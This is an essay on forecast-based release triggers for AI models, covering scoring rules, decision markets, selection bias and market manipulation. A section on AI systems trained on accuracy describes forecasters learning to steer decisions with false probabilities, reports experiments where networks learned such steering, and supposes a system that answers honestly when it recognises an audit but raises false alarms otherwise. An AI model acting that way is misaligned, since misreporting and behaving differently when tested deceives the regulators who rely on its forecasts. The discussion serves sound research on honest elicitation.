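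Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for a question with two outcomes, a scoring rule can guarantee a small error if there is a known limit on how steeply the outcome responds to the forecast. Their rule makes the penalty for a given error rise exponentially with the reported probability, so that the penalty for misreporting outweighs the gain from steering. Suppose a one-point change in the forecast can move the risk by up to one point, and the developer wants the error to stay below about 0.7 points. Under their rule, the penalty for a small mistake near 67% would have to be about 130,000 times the penalty for the same mistake near 50%. They prove that any rule with such a guarantee has penalties that vary exponentially. The guarantee also doesn't cover a hard threshold, because the response there is infinitely steep.

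No scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small when a question has three or more possible outcomes, such as no incident, a minor incident and a catastrophe. A developer could ask about each outcome separately, but would still face the exponential stakes.

### Paying a salary and auditing the forecaster

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, suggests separating pay from the outcome. Chan first adds a penalty for misreporting to ordinary accuracy scores and finds that it reduces the distortion but never removes it, however large the penalty. In one version of the model, the true probability moves towards the forecast. If it starts at 20% and moves a quarter of the way to the forecast, a forecaster paid by the Brier score would do best to report 5% when there are no audits. An expected penalty equal to the squared gap between the report and the original 20%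 raises the best report to 15%, and a penalty five times as large raises it to 18.6%.

Under Chan's remedy, forecasters get a fixed salary and face only the audit penalty. They then gain nothing from an easily predicted outcome, and their best report is exactly 20%. The argument does not depend on how the forecast changes events, so the remedy should also work for a trigger. It would also reward forecasters for reporting the figure a developer needs, the risk before anyone reacts.

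But the expected penalty depends on the true probability. As Chan acknowledges, a false forecast may look as plausible as a true one, and an auditor who knew the true risk could tell the developer directly. A more realistic audit would compare the reported forecast with the forecaster's notes and calculations, much as investigators might demand documents from a bank that had misstated an economic figure. Such an audit could catch a panel that calculated 2% and published 10.1%, but not one that left no record of its reasoning.

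### Forecasts for options nobody takes

A developer can ask for two forecasts, one of harm if it releases and one of harm if it delays. This can make correct answers possible again, but the developer can score only the forecast for the option it takes.

Suppose a model has a 5% risk if released and 0.5% if delayed, and the developer accepts risks up to 10%. If a forecaster honestly reports both numbers, the developer releases the model, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.0475 (lower is better). If the forecaster instead reports 30% for release, the developer delays the model. The developer then scores only the accurate 0.5% forecast, so the expected score improves to 0.005, and the developer never learns that the 30% was false. The forecaster can repeat this for every model. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* describes such manipulation as costless after the fact because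 trades on rejected options are void.

For a common harm such as fraud, forecasters can instead steer the developer towards release. Suppose a release makes a wave of fraud 97% likely and a delay lowers this to 50%. If the developer picks whichever option has the lower forecast, a forecaster can report 97% for release and 99% for delay. The developer then releases the model, and the forecaster's expected score is 0.03 instead of the 0.25 that honest forecasts would have given.

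*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how paying for accuracy can reward steering in a decision market, where traders earn money for improving on the previous forecast. In its example, a company will invest in solar or wind power, whichever has the higher forecast chance of making a profit. The current forecasts are two-thirds for solar and two-fifths for wind. The last trader knows that solar's true chance is only one-third and agrees with the wind forecast. The trader can earn money for correcting the solar forecast only if the company invests in solar. If the trader corrects only that forecast, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns nothing because the wind forecast was already right. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and pays for the correction.

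Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if a decision-maker always takes the option a single forecaster rates best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee both the right choice and an honest forecast for it. But a rule that gives higher scores when things go well can do better.

### Giving every option a chance

Chen and colleagues restore honesty in decision markets by choosing at random. The decision-maker can strongly favour the best-looking option but must give every other option some chance. If option $a$ has probability $\phi_a$ and the decision-maker takes it, the forecaster's usual score $s_a$ is divided by $\phi_a$. The expected total is

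$$\sum_a \phi_a\times\frac{s_a}{\phi_a}=\sum_a s_a,$$

which is what the forecaster would expect if the decision-maker could try every option and score every forecast. The probabilities cancel, so steering the choice gains nothing. Chen and colleagues also prove that a decision market can't have this property if any option has no chance at all. They compare the method to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will work on every question if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to come up.

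For a trigger, this means sometimes releasing a model that the forecasters have judged dangerous. With a 1% chance of release, the overall risk for the model in the first example rises from 2% to

$$0.99\times2\%+0.01\times20\%=2.18\%.$$

If the harm is a fraud wave that costs 10 million dollars, the extra 0.18 percentage points of risk add 18,000 dollars in expected losses, which may be a fair price for honest forecasts. If the harm is a biological incident that kills a million people, as in Abaluck's example, the same lottery adds 1,800 expected deaths each time it is run. After running it on 20 dangerous models, the developer would have an 18% chance of having released at least one.

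It is hard to see who could commit to such a lottery. A developer that drew "release" when its own forecasters put the risk at 20% would have good reason to ignore the draw. A regulator that honoured the draw would have to tell anyone harmed that the model was released to keep forecasters honest. Chen and colleagues themselves call such a commitment "possibly noncredible". They note that forecasters only have to believe in the lottery, which might tempt a developer to bluff. The bluff would be hard to detect from the results, since even a real 1% lottery has a 60% chance of producing no release in 50 draws. But forecasters who doubted that anyone would release a dangerous model could go back to raising false alarms.

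Randomly delaying models that look safe would be much easier to accept than randomly releasing models that look dangerous. However, it would test only forecasts about delays. To find out whether a warning about release was a false alarm, someone has to release the model despite the warning. A trial with a few hundred vetted users would be safer than a full release, but it wouldn't test forecasts about a full release.

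Lowering the probability reduces the danger, but the developer then has to multiply scores on the release forecast by a larger number, 100 at 1% and 1,000 at 0.1%. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) applies this to ordinary trading. A contract on harm given release would pay 100 dollars if the 1% draw came up and the harm followed. With a true risk of 20%, it would be worth 20 cents, and its buyers would lose their money 998 times in 1,000. Buyers could never lose more than they had paid, which makes the market simple to join, but the sponsor takes on the liability. After selling 10,000 contracts at 20 cents, it would have collected 2,000 dollars and might owe a million while also dealing with the incident. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could take over some of this liability, but insurance would not make it easier to release the model.

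### Paying for good results

A developer could avoid the lottery by rewarding its adviser for good results instead of accurate forecasts. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an adviser who recommends an action and predicts what will follow. If the adviser's pay depends on the Brier score, they can earn more by recommending a certain failure than a promising project whose results are hard to predict. An adviser who owns a share in the outcome also wants the best result. The decision-maker can also offer shares at a range of prices. The adviser buys until the price exceeds what they think a share is worth, which reveals how well they expect the recommended action to turn out.

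Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, beyond the recommendation and its expected value, no payment can strictly reward an honest prediction of the results without making the recommendation unreliable. A developer could therefore learn that the adviser favours a delay, and how good they expect it to be overall, but couldn't also pay for an accurate probability of a cyberattack. This is a serious limitation for a trigger, which compares a probability with a threshold. If there are several advisers, none can be allowed to bet against the project, since they could then profit from bad advice.

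Someone also has to put a value on every outcome. Hudson objects that this is difficult in general, and that an outcome may change what the decision-maker values or can report. For a release decision, a regulator would have to say how many months of delay are worth a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk of a disaster. Giving the adviser shares in the developer would avoid that question, but it would reward commercial success rather than safety. An adviser can also lose only what they own, so in a catastrophe their loss would be far smaller than the harm done.

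### Making forecasters compete

Hudson keeps payment for accuracy but has two or more forecasters compete. Each forecaster receives their own score minus the average score of the others:

$$S_i=s_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}s_j.$$

Here a higher $s$ means a better forecast for the option the decision-maker takes. Since the payments add up to zero, an easily predicted outcome raises everyone's $s$ equally and changes nobody's pay. A forecaster can gain only by being more accurate than the others.

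In the example with risks of 5% and 0.5%, suppose two forecasters both exaggerate the risk of release to 30%. The developer delays the model, and the forecasters score equally because both gave the same accurate forecast for a delay. Now suppose one of them reports 5% for release, and the developer goes by the lower figure. It releases the model, and the honest forecaster outscores the other by an expected $0.25^2=0.0625$. Either forecaster can gain this way, so the shared exaggeration is not stable.

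Hudson's main theorem assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities and that the decision-maker considers only the most favourable forecast for each option. In every equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing their own report, the decision-maker chooses the option it would prefer if it knew those probabilities, and the forecasts for that option are honest. Forecasters can't gain by lying about the rejected options, but they may not lose by it either. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike and all forecasters alike, only this kind of zero-sum scoring can achieve this result.

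A safety trigger that considers only the most favourable forecast is dangerous. If one forecaster mistakenly puts the risk of release at 5% and another correctly says 30%, the developer releases the model. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that both forecasters know the truth. Hudson accepts that a decision-maker may be unwilling to discard half the information when forecasters disagree. He proves that averaging also works with two forecasters, under fairly weak assumptions about the decision-maker's preferences. In this example the average would be 17.5%, high enough to delay the release. With three or more forecasters, one honest forecaster may be unable to move the average far enough to expose the others. The decision-maker can fix this by occasionally leaving a random forecaster out of the average.

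The assumption of shared knowledge is harder to relax. Suppose the true risks are 12% with release and 2% with delay, so the developer should delay. An insider knows this, while a rival believes that the risk with release is 25%. Both correctly forecast 2% with delay, so the insider gains nothing if the developer delays. But if the insider reports 10% for release and the developer uses the lower of the two forecasts, it releases the model. The insider's forecast is then off by two points and the rival's by 13, so the insider's expected gain is $0.13^2-0.02^2=0.0165$. The insider profits by steering the developer towards the option whose risk the rival misjudges. Averaging the forecasts would prevent this lie, but if the rival misjudged the risk with delay instead, an insider could still overstate the risk of release to cause a delay. Forecasters who all knew the same things would avoid the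 problem, but a developer usually consults several because they know different things.

Competition between forecasters does make randomising less risky. The longer first version of *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) shows that, with zero-sum scoring and a suitable decision rule, a decision-maker can randomise only among options it would be willing to take if it knew the truth. For example, a developer could choose at random between two acceptable sets of safeguards and get honest forecasts for both. A release that everyone considers unacceptable would have no chance of being chosen, but the developer would have no guarantee of an accurate forecast of how bad that release would be.

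### AI systems trained on accuracy

Few people on a forecasting panel would work out that 10.1% scores better than 20%, and many would be ashamed to report it. A system trained on many scored forecasts might learn to report the better-scoring number without anyone intending it. But ordinary training uses past events, whose outcomes a forecast can't change, so it doesn't reward steering. Hudson lists several ways this behaviour could still arise. A system might search for the report with the best expected score, or learn to maximise its score on historical questions and keep doing so on live ones. Developers might also select systems by their results, or build powerful ones by some method other than the usual small adjustments to reduce error.

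Selection seems the most likely way that rewarding accuracy would reward steering among the evaluators Abaluck proposes. If a regulator keeps the evaluators with the best scores on live release decisions, it will tend to keep those that cause delays and then predict that nothing will happen. The regulator could instead select them on questions whose answers nobody acts on, such as the benchmark results Abaluck suggests. This would stop the selection from rewarding steering, but it would not show how the evaluators behave once they know that a release depends on them.

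Training can also be designed to remove the reward for steering the decision. Oesterheld and colleagues recommend treating the outcome as fixed whenever the system updates its forecast, so that it gains nothing from its own influence. If training settles, it settles on a self-consistent forecast, and if there are several, it does not favor the one with the more predictable outcome. They show a similar result for prediction markets where each trader has little weight. Neither approach helps when a hard threshold means that no self-consistent forecast exists.

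Hudson tested zero-sum scoring on small neural networks. A simulated decision-maker chose among eight actions with eight possible outcomes and tended to favour the actions with better forecasts. Hudson deliberately let the networks learn from their effect on the choice. Under ordinary accuracy training, the networks became most accurate about the actions the decision-maker took, but their accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an initial improvement. The decision-maker's results stopped improving at about the same time. The distortion reinforced itself, because the worse a network's forecast for an action was, the more it raised its score by steering the decision-maker away from that action. With zero-sum training, both accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

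In a second experiment, Hudson took networks that had already learned to steer and tried to train them to stop. Making two slightly different forecasts from the same network compete reduced steering faster and more completely than removing the reward for it. These results are encouraging, but they come from a very simple environment with no real data.

AI forecasters fit the theorem's assumptions better than people do, because a regulator can run two copies of one system with the same information. But copies that always give identical answers score zero whether or not they are honest. The incentive to be honest works only if each copy treats the other's answer as fixed when choosing its own.

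Chan notes that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm, but a regulator could audit an AI system in a way that would be impossible with a person, by asking it the same question in two separate runs. In one run, the regulator tells the system that its answer will decide whether the model is released, and in the other that nobody will act on it. The system should normally give the same probability of harm given release in both runs, and a large difference would be evidence of steering. A system that recognises the comparison as a test could still answer honestly both times and then raise a false alarm when the decision is real.

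## Why harm given release is not the harm that release would cause

A forecast of harm given release can mislead a developer even when the forecasters are honest and have every reason to be accurate. The forecast describes the models that the developer chooses to release, and the developer bases that choice partly on evidence of how dangerous they are.

Suppose half of a developer's models are safe, with a 2% risk of harm if released, and half are unsafe, with a 30% risk. The developer's internal tests stop 80% of the unsafe models and none of the safe ones, and a model that it stops causes no harm. For 100 models, the expected numbers are:

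| | Safe | Unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Released after testing | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Harmful releases, with testing | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Harmful releases, if the developer released everything | 1 | 15 | 16 |

With testing, harm follows 4 releases out of 60, or 6.7%. If the developer released everything, harm would follow 16% of releases. Forecasters who know all this will report 6.7% for harm given release, and over many releases their forecasts will be well calibrated.

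Now suppose the developer accepts risks up to 10% and takes the 6.7% as permission to relax its tests to save time. If the tests stop only 40% of the unsafe models, 30 of them are released and the risk per release rises to 12.5%. With no tests, it is 16%. The original number was low because the tests were stopping unsafe models, but the developer took it as a sign that its models were fairly safe.

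The 6.7% figure is right only for deciding whether to release a model that has passed the tests. For a model that has failed them, the risk is 30%, and for a developer deciding whether to test at all, the risk of releasing without testing is 16%. Forecasters could prevent the mix-up by giving separate forecasts for release after a pass and release despite a failure. This follows Boeken and colleagues' general advice to condition on whatever separates the forecast from the outcome. The forecast would also have to specify the tests, since a pass is weaker evidence of safety if the developer has relaxed them.

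Comparing release with delay can mislead the developer even more. Suppose the developer delays the models that fail and adds safeguards that remove three-quarters of their risk before releasing them. All the delayed models are unsafe, so harm given delay is a quarter of 30%, or 7.5%, while harm given release is still 6.7%. Delay looks slightly more dangerous than release, although it would cut any model's risk by three-quarters.

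To see why, consider what would have happened if the developer had delayed the 60 models it released. Their risk would have been a quarter of 6.7%, or 1.7%. In percentage points,

$$6.7-7.5=\underbrace{(6.7-1.7)}_{\text{effect of release}}+\underbrace{(1.7-7.5)}_{\text{selection}}=5.0-5.8.$$

Releasing those models added 5 points of risk, but they were already more than 5 points safer than the delayed ones, so the selection term outweighs the effect of release.

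### The dispute over decision markets

People who study decision markets have argued about this problem for years. In a 2002 talk, *Conditional Markets*, the economist Hanson explained how such markets could advise a government on whether to move troops. Traders buy and sell tickets that pay a dollar if the troops move, and others that pay a dollar if the troops move and war follows. Dividing the second price by the first gives the probability of war given the move, which the government can compare with the probability of war if the troops stay. In the release example, a ticket on "release and harm" would cost 4 cents and a ticket on "release" 60 cents, so the probability of harm given release would be 6.7%.

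Hanson wanted to use these markets to govern. Under what he calls futarchy, people vote on goals, and markets determine which policies would best achieve them. As with other prediction markets, the appeal is that traders risk their own money on what they know.

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2025) objects that conditional markets reveal what tends to accompany a decision, which may not be what the decision causes. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that the vitamin does little. A market on whether someone will die, conditional on a high vitamin D level, would reflect these other differences as well as any effect of the vitamin.

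A decision can also reveal something about the person who makes it. In another of Dynomight's examples, Tesla's chair might have come to hate Elon Musk. Firing him would suggest that she does and that she might damage the company, so traders who think a new chief executive would do better could still expect a lower share price if he is fired. In AI, a release could suggest that a developer is racing a rival and cutting corners elsewhere. Harm given release would then be greater than the harm the release itself would cause.

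Dynomight argues that the prices may not even rank the options correctly. In one example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders buy contracts on each coin that pay a dollar for heads, but only the coin with the higher price is flipped, and buyers of the other contract get their money back. If other traders may discover which kind of coin B is before the market closes, a contract on B is worth more than one on A, because if B always lands tails, its price will probably fall below A's and its buyers will get refunds. Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market, revealing the truth about coin B a day before the close, and traders bid B well above A before the reveal.

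The same reversal could occur with AI models. If one model has a known risk of 8% and the other is an untested model from the release example, their prices would be 8 cents and 6.7 cents. The untested model would look safer, although releasing it without tests carries twice the risk.

Dynomight proves that if a market cancels bets whenever its price is too low, no payout formula can make traders bid what they believe. Two traders who disagree only about the cancelled cases expect the same payout. For example, if the models that the tests stop would have caused harm 90% of the time instead of 30%, the contract on harm given release would still cost 6.7 cents, but releasing every model would lead to harm in 40% of cases.

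One commenter replied that the coin argument works only for bids too low to affect the decision. A trader who thinks a coin has a 40% chance of heads may pay 45 cents if it is flipped only when the price exceeds 50 cents, because a flip would mean that others had evidence favoring heads. But a trader whose own bid could push the price over 50 cents has to consider what the coin is worth. This limits the damage to rankings, though it doesn't make the price of an option that is unlikely to be chosen accurate.

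### Hanson's replies, tested on the release example

#### Timing

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that the coin prices are biased and says that the bias arises only when traders set a price, new information then arrives, and someone uses that information to decide. He proposes holding a market just before each decision and including waiting as one of the options.

This works well in the example if the market opens before any tests. Traders would put the risk of harm at 16% if the developer releases the model now, untested. If it tests first, they would put the overall risk at 4%, because the tests will stop 40 models in 100 and 4 of the remaining 60 will cause harm. By comparing the two prices, the developer can see how much testing reduces the risk, which it could not see from the 6.7%. A second market after the tests could then help it decide whether to release.

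But if the developer keeps the results secret, the price in that second market is 6.7 cents for every model, including those that have failed. Moving the market closer to the decision makes no difference, because the developer already has the information that traders lack.

#### Decision-makers who know no more than traders

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson says that conditional and causal estimates differ only if the decision uses information that the prices lack. The decision-maker can therefore avoid this difference by publishing what it knows, letting insiders trade, or letting the market decide directly.

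Publishing whether the model passed is the best of the three options for a release decision. Once traders know the result, they can price the contract at 6.7 or 30 cents, and either price equals the risk of releasing that model. The developer would not have to disclose details of a failure that might help an attacker.

Insider trading is less promising. An employee who knows that a model has failed might want to buy the contract at 6.7 cents, since it would be worth 30 if the release went ahead. But the employee knows that the developer will stop the release and refund the trade. The employee would earn nothing by trading, so the price may never reflect what they know.

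If the market decides and nobody has test results, traders will price every model at 16 cents. This removes the bias, but a developer with a 10% risk limit would then release nothing, including the 50 safe models. With its test results, it could release 60 models at a risk of 6.7%. A decision-maker can always discard information until it knows no more than the traders, but a developer with good tests would be foolish to do so.

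Hanson also thinks the bias is rarely large enough to change a decision. He built a worst case in which a board knows exactly what a company would be worth with and without its chief executive, while traders know only the range of possibilities. Market prices then wrongly imply that the company should keep the executive. He found no such reversal for most other patterns of possible values. This is less reassuring for AI, because a developer runs safety tests so that its decisions will depend on danger. Better tests widen the gap between the conditional forecast and the risk of releasing everything.

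Random decisions would remove the bias but have the drawback already described for dangerous models, so Hanson suggests the milder step of randomly rejecting 5% of the changes that the market approves. In the example, the developer would randomly hold back 5% of the models that had passed. The rest would contain the same mix of safe and unsafe models, so harm given release would still be 6.7%. Hanson acknowledges that his method doesn't protect the estimate for adopted proposals from bias, and a release trigger needs that estimate.

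*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) avoids randomising by having experts forecast something people can observe whatever the decision. The contract on a model's test score, described earlier, would work this way if the developer ran the test whether or not it released the model.

#### Does the bias survive if the market decides?

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, a critique of Hanson, argues that a market can create the bias by itself. If traders believe that a country builds giant bronze bulls only in good times, they will expect prosperity in any future where the market approves one. A market could therefore approve a wasteful statue, and it could reject a useful bailout because traders associate bailouts with bad times. The argument divides a conditional comparison into a signalling value and a policy effect, much like the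 two terms in the calculation for delayed models.

Hanson has the stronger argument in the simplest case. The critic's model assumes that approval is more likely in good times, but it needs to explain how a market could produce that pattern. If the decision depends only on the final prices and everyone can see them, learning the decision tells traders nothing new. The objection is stronger if early prices count towards the decision, or if someone can overrule the market. It also applies to some extent to the rejected option, because trades on that option are void and nobody loses money on a mistaken belief about it.

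The critic offers one piece of evidence from a company, and calls it circumstantial. In the mid-2000s, Ford ran markets on whether customers would like particular car features if the company tested them. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that features with low or moderate prices did much worse than the prices implied. Traders may have reasoned that a silly feature must have hidden merit if Ford chose to test it. That would make prices too high for untested features but about right for tested ones. The results appear to include both kinds, because some of the features never went to customers, so they can't show whether traders reasoned this way.

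### Optimism and MetaDAO

Most real decision markets are in the crypto industry, where people can easily mistake a conditional price for an estimate of a causal effect. *PIP-72*, a proposal to fund such markets at the crypto organisation Velora, suggests asking what Velora's token will be worth if trading volume exceeds a target. The proposal presents these markets as a way to explore how events might affect the organisation, but a general crypto boom would raise both the volume and the token price.

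#### Optimism's grants

In 2025 Optimism, a collective behind a network of blockchains, used a market to choose five of 22 projects for grants of 100,000 OP (its own token) each. A council of reviewers also chose from the same list. Forecasters estimated how much the money deposited in each project would grow over 84 days if the project received a grant, and the five projects with the highest forecasts won. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, 430 people made 5,898 trades, after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots. They traded with play money, though Optimism gave the best forecasters prizes totalling 10,000 OP.

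Deposits in the market's five choices grew by about 32.5 million dollars more than in the council's top five. Two projects were on both lists, and most of the difference came from a single project that the council had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. The market's forecasts were poor, however. They totaled about 239 million dollars of growth for its five choices, which Optimism estimates was roughly 200 million too high. The project with the highest forecast, 59 million dollars, had no deposits by the measure used. A critic in *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance*, a later thread on Optimism's forum, attributed most of the actual growth to rising prices rather than new deposits.

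Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* also tests whether the grants caused growth, by comparing projects just above and just below the market's cutoff. The fifth- and sixth-ranked projects had almost identical forecasts, so which of them won a grant was close to chance. Across 8,514 daily observations, the grants seemed to increase deposits, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after the analysts accounted for each project's earlier growth.

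This is the right kind of comparison for separating selection from causation, but it couldn't have worked well here. Only five projects counted as funded and 17 as unfunded, and five of those 17, including the project ranked sixth, had received a grant of the same size from the council. The trial was also poorly suited to detecting the bias. The market itself determined the winners, so forecasters had little reason to infer hidden information from the choice, and any effect would have been small compared with an error of 200 million dollars.

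#### MetaDAO's proposals

MetaDAO, a platform on the Solana blockchain, lets organisations make real decisions this way using real-money markets. For each proposal, traders buy and sell the organisation's token in two markets, one where trades stand only if the proposal passes and one where they stand only if it fails. Reflexivity Research's *MetaDAO Overview* explains that a proposal passes if the token's average price in the first market exceeds its average in the second by a set percentage. Trading lasts three days by default.

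Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* counts 62 decisions at nine organisations between the platform's launch in November 2023 and early 2025. From May 2024, traders made 10,318 trades totalling $2.26 million, or about $54,000 per decision.

Averaging over three days makes a price harder to distort with a last-minute trade, but it brings back the sequence that Hanson warns against, since early trades count and news can arrive later. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* gives an example in which someone proposes a marketing campaign costing 600,000 dollars. It has a 20% chance of including a valuable partner, which would make it worth 1.2 million. Otherwise it is worth 100,000. On average the organisation loses

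$$600{,}000-(0.2\times1{,}200{,}000+0.8\times100{,}000)=280{,}000$$

dollars. But if the answer will come out during trading, traders expect the proposal to pass mainly when the partner has signed, so they pay more for the token in the "pass" market. That can be enough to get the proposal approved. The post notes that its figures overstate the effect, because some bad versions of the campaign would pass too.

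People can also intervene. A filing published by Blockworks describes six key-holders, any three of whom can remove or cancel a proposal. If they ever did so because of something traders didn't know, approval would again carry information.

Researchers can't measure the size of the bias from MetaDAO's records. After a proposal passes, they can compare the token's later price with the forecast for passing, but they can't observe what the token would have been worth if the proposal had failed. They could compare narrow passes with narrow failures, as Optimism did, but 62 decisions at nine organisations would leave few close calls. An AI developer is likely to know far more than outside traders about its own models, so selection should matter more for releases than in either of these cases.

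### Abaluck's choice of conditional forecasts

Abaluck would in principle prefer forecasts of how each possible measure would change the risk, but he relies on conditional forecasts as an alarm because each measure's effect would depend heavily on the details. This is a good reason for measures such as a delay, whose effect depends on how long it lasts and what the developer does in the meantime. It is a weaker reason for release as planned, since the plan already supplies most of the details. The release example also shows that a conditional forecast can fail as an alarm. A regulator with a 10% threshold would see a forecast of 6.7% and do nothing. That would be fine while the tests remained strict, but if they later stopped fewer than 60% of the unsafe models, the true risk would exceed the threshold.

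Abaluck's evaluators, unlike traders, could read the developer's test results, so their forecast for a model that is ready for release should come close to the risk of releasing it. The gap would be larger for a forecast made a year ahead. An evaluator asked today about harm if OpenAI deploys GPT-7 by June 2028 doesn't know how the later tests will turn out. If it expects OpenAI to hold back a model that does badly on them, it will report something nearer 6.7% than 16%.

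Abaluck could narrow the gap by adding the tests to the stated condition, where he already lists the safeguards. The evaluators would then give one forecast for deploying GPT-7 after it passes specified tests and another for deploying it without those tests. If OpenAI later weakened the tests, the first forecast would no longer apply, and the regulator would have to use the second.

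## Forecasters, traders and developers with a stake in the decision

The forecasters and traders discussed so far have wanted a good score or a profitable trade. Once a forecast decides whether a developer may release its model, people can also gain from influencing the forecast, even if their own predictions are wrong. Suppose a regulator delays any model whose forecast risk is above 10%. A developer has a model with a 15% risk, and a delay would cost it 10 million dollars. A rival would pick up some of the developer's customers during the delay, and a campaigner wants the delay because they think AI development is moving too fast.

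Forecasters, traders and developers with a stake in the decision can report forecasts they don't believe, trade to move a price, change the outcome itself, or withhold information from the forecasters.

| Behaviour | Developer facing the delay | Rival that gains from it | Campaigner who wants it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shading a forecast | Its staff report less than they believe | Its experts report more than they believe | Reports more than they believe |
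| Moving a price | Sells contracts on harm | Buys them | Buys them |
| Changing the outcome | Adds safeguards, or keeps incidents from counting | Helps an incident to happen, or to count | The same, if willing to go that far |
| Withholding information | Keeps back bad test results | Keeps quiet if a similar model of its own proved harmless | Leaves out evidence that the model is safe |

The developer has the most influence, because it holds the test results and controls the model. Some of that influence is welcome, and the trigger has worked if the developer adds safeguards that lower the risk to 8%.

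Forecasters who shade their forecasts risk only their score or reputation, and the effect depends on how the regulator combines the forecasts. If a safer model has a 5% risk, and nine members of a panel of ten report 5% while the campaigner reports 60%, the average is 10.5% and the regulator delays the model. If the other nine report 15% for the model with a 15% risk, an employee of the developer who reports 0% lowers the average only to 13.5%. One forecaster can raise an average of small probabilities much more than they can lower it, because no forecast can go below 0%. Shading would not change the median in either case.

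### When moving the price pays

Suppose the regulator instead uses a market where all trades are void if it delays the model, so the price doesn't already account for a delay. Without manipulation, the contract on the developer's model would trade at 15 cents. To get the model released, the developer has to sell contracts, probably through someone else's account, until the price falls to 10 cents.

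If it takes $k$ contracts to move the price by one cent, a move of $d$ cents takes $kd$ contracts, which the developer sells for $d/2$ cents less than they are worth on average. Its expected loss in cents, if the trades stand, is

$$L=\frac{kd^2}{2}.$$

In a thin market where $k$ is 100,000, the five-cent move takes 500,000 contracts and loses 12,500 dollars. Let $V$ be the value of the changed decision and $s$ the amount by which the trading raises the chance of getting it. Manipulation pays when

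$$sV>\text{expected trading loss}.$$

A delay voids the developer's trades, so it bears the loss only if it succeeds. The condition is therefore $sV>sL$, which simplifies to $V>L$, and here $V$ is 800 times $L$.

Manipulation is even easier for people who want a delay. To stop the release of a model with a 5% risk, the rival buys until the price is just above 10 cents. If this stops the release, the trades are voided and the rival gets its money back. It loses money only if the price falls back in time for the release to go ahead, so the attempt is worthwhile if $sV>(1-s)L$. Even with a 10% chance of success, the rival would gain on average if a delay were worth more than 112,500 dollars to it. The campaigner may have no financial stake in the decision, but needs only about 37,500 dollars to buy the contracts. The experiment in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* suggests that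 people may exploit such voided trades less than this reasoning implies.

These calculations assume that nobody trades against the manipulator. If other traders know that the developer's contract is worth 15 cents and keep buying at 10, the developer loses five cents on each contract it sells them. They would have to buy 200 million contracts, for 20 million dollars, before the developer's loss matched the cost of the delay. That is nearly as much as the 25 million dollars of trading Asterisk found across dozens of AI markets. A thin market can go unmanipulated for years while nothing depends on it, then become worth manipulating once a regulator ties a large release to its price.

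The loss grows with the square of the size of the move, so a one-cent move would cost only 500 dollars. Manipulation is therefore cheapest for models close to the threshold, where a wrong decision does the least harm.

### Why some manipulators failed in the laboratory

In a 2006 experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter, some traders earned a bonus that rose with the median price, so they wanted a high price whatever the asset was worth. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) write in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* that the manipulation was ineffective because the other traders knew the direction of the bias and allowed for it.

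In *Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?* (2007), Oprea, Porter and colleagues added observers, the people a manipulator would want to fool, to an experimental market. Traders received clues, each with a two-thirds chance of being right, about whether an asset was worth 0 or 100. The observers could not trade, but they watched the market and guessed the asset's value. Some traders earned a bonus for every observer who guessed a particular value. These traders tried to move prices, but the observers were no less accurate.

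Deck and colleagues kept the clues and the observers but put the manipulator in a much stronger position. Eight ordinary traders had 300 units of laboratory money each. In most rounds, one manipulator joined them with 1,200 units, a third of all the money in the market. The manipulator knew the right answer and was paid only according to how much the observers staked on the wrong one.

Without manipulators, the correlation between the average price and the price justified by all eight clues together was 0.69, or 0.59 when the ordinary traders had more money. With manipulators, it was 0.02. Observers with earlier experience of the experiment did no better than chance, and inexperienced observers tended to stake more on the wrong answer. The manipulators also made a trading profit in almost 70% of their rounds, although they had no reason to try. They probably profited because they knew the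 answer, so an insider's trading loss in the break-even condition can be negative.

Deck and colleagues ran only one session for each version of the market. The same eight people traded in all 20 rounds, so an unusual group could account for part of the difference. But the experiments' designs also give reason to expect it. The earlier manipulators paid for their own losses, and each had a reason to let the others spend the money to move the price. In the 2006 experiment, everyone also knew which way the manipulators wanted to push it. Oprea and colleagues asked observers only for a guess of 0 or 100, so a price that moved someone from 99% confidence to 51% would not have shown up as an error. A shift of that size would matter a great deal to a regulator with a threshold of 10%.

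A developer with a release at stake is more like the lone, well-funded manipulator than the earlier manipulators. Campaigners are more like the earlier ones, since each would be happy to let someone else pay for the manipulation.

Outstanding offers still carried some information in the manipulated rounds. The manipulators took part in 57% of trades but made only 22% of the offers, and the observers who earned the most watched the balance between offers to buy and offers to sell. A regulator could watch this balance too, at least until manipulators learned to post misleading offers.

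#### Do manipulators attract people who correct them?

Hanson argues in *Rah Price Manipulators* that manipulators should make prices more accurate, because their trades are unrelated to the asset's value and the money they lose attracts informed traders. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) derives this result in a model where other traders are unsure what price the manipulator is aiming for. In that model, the manipulator's average target has no effect on the price, and more uncertainty about the target can improve accuracy because it raises the reward for finding out the truth.

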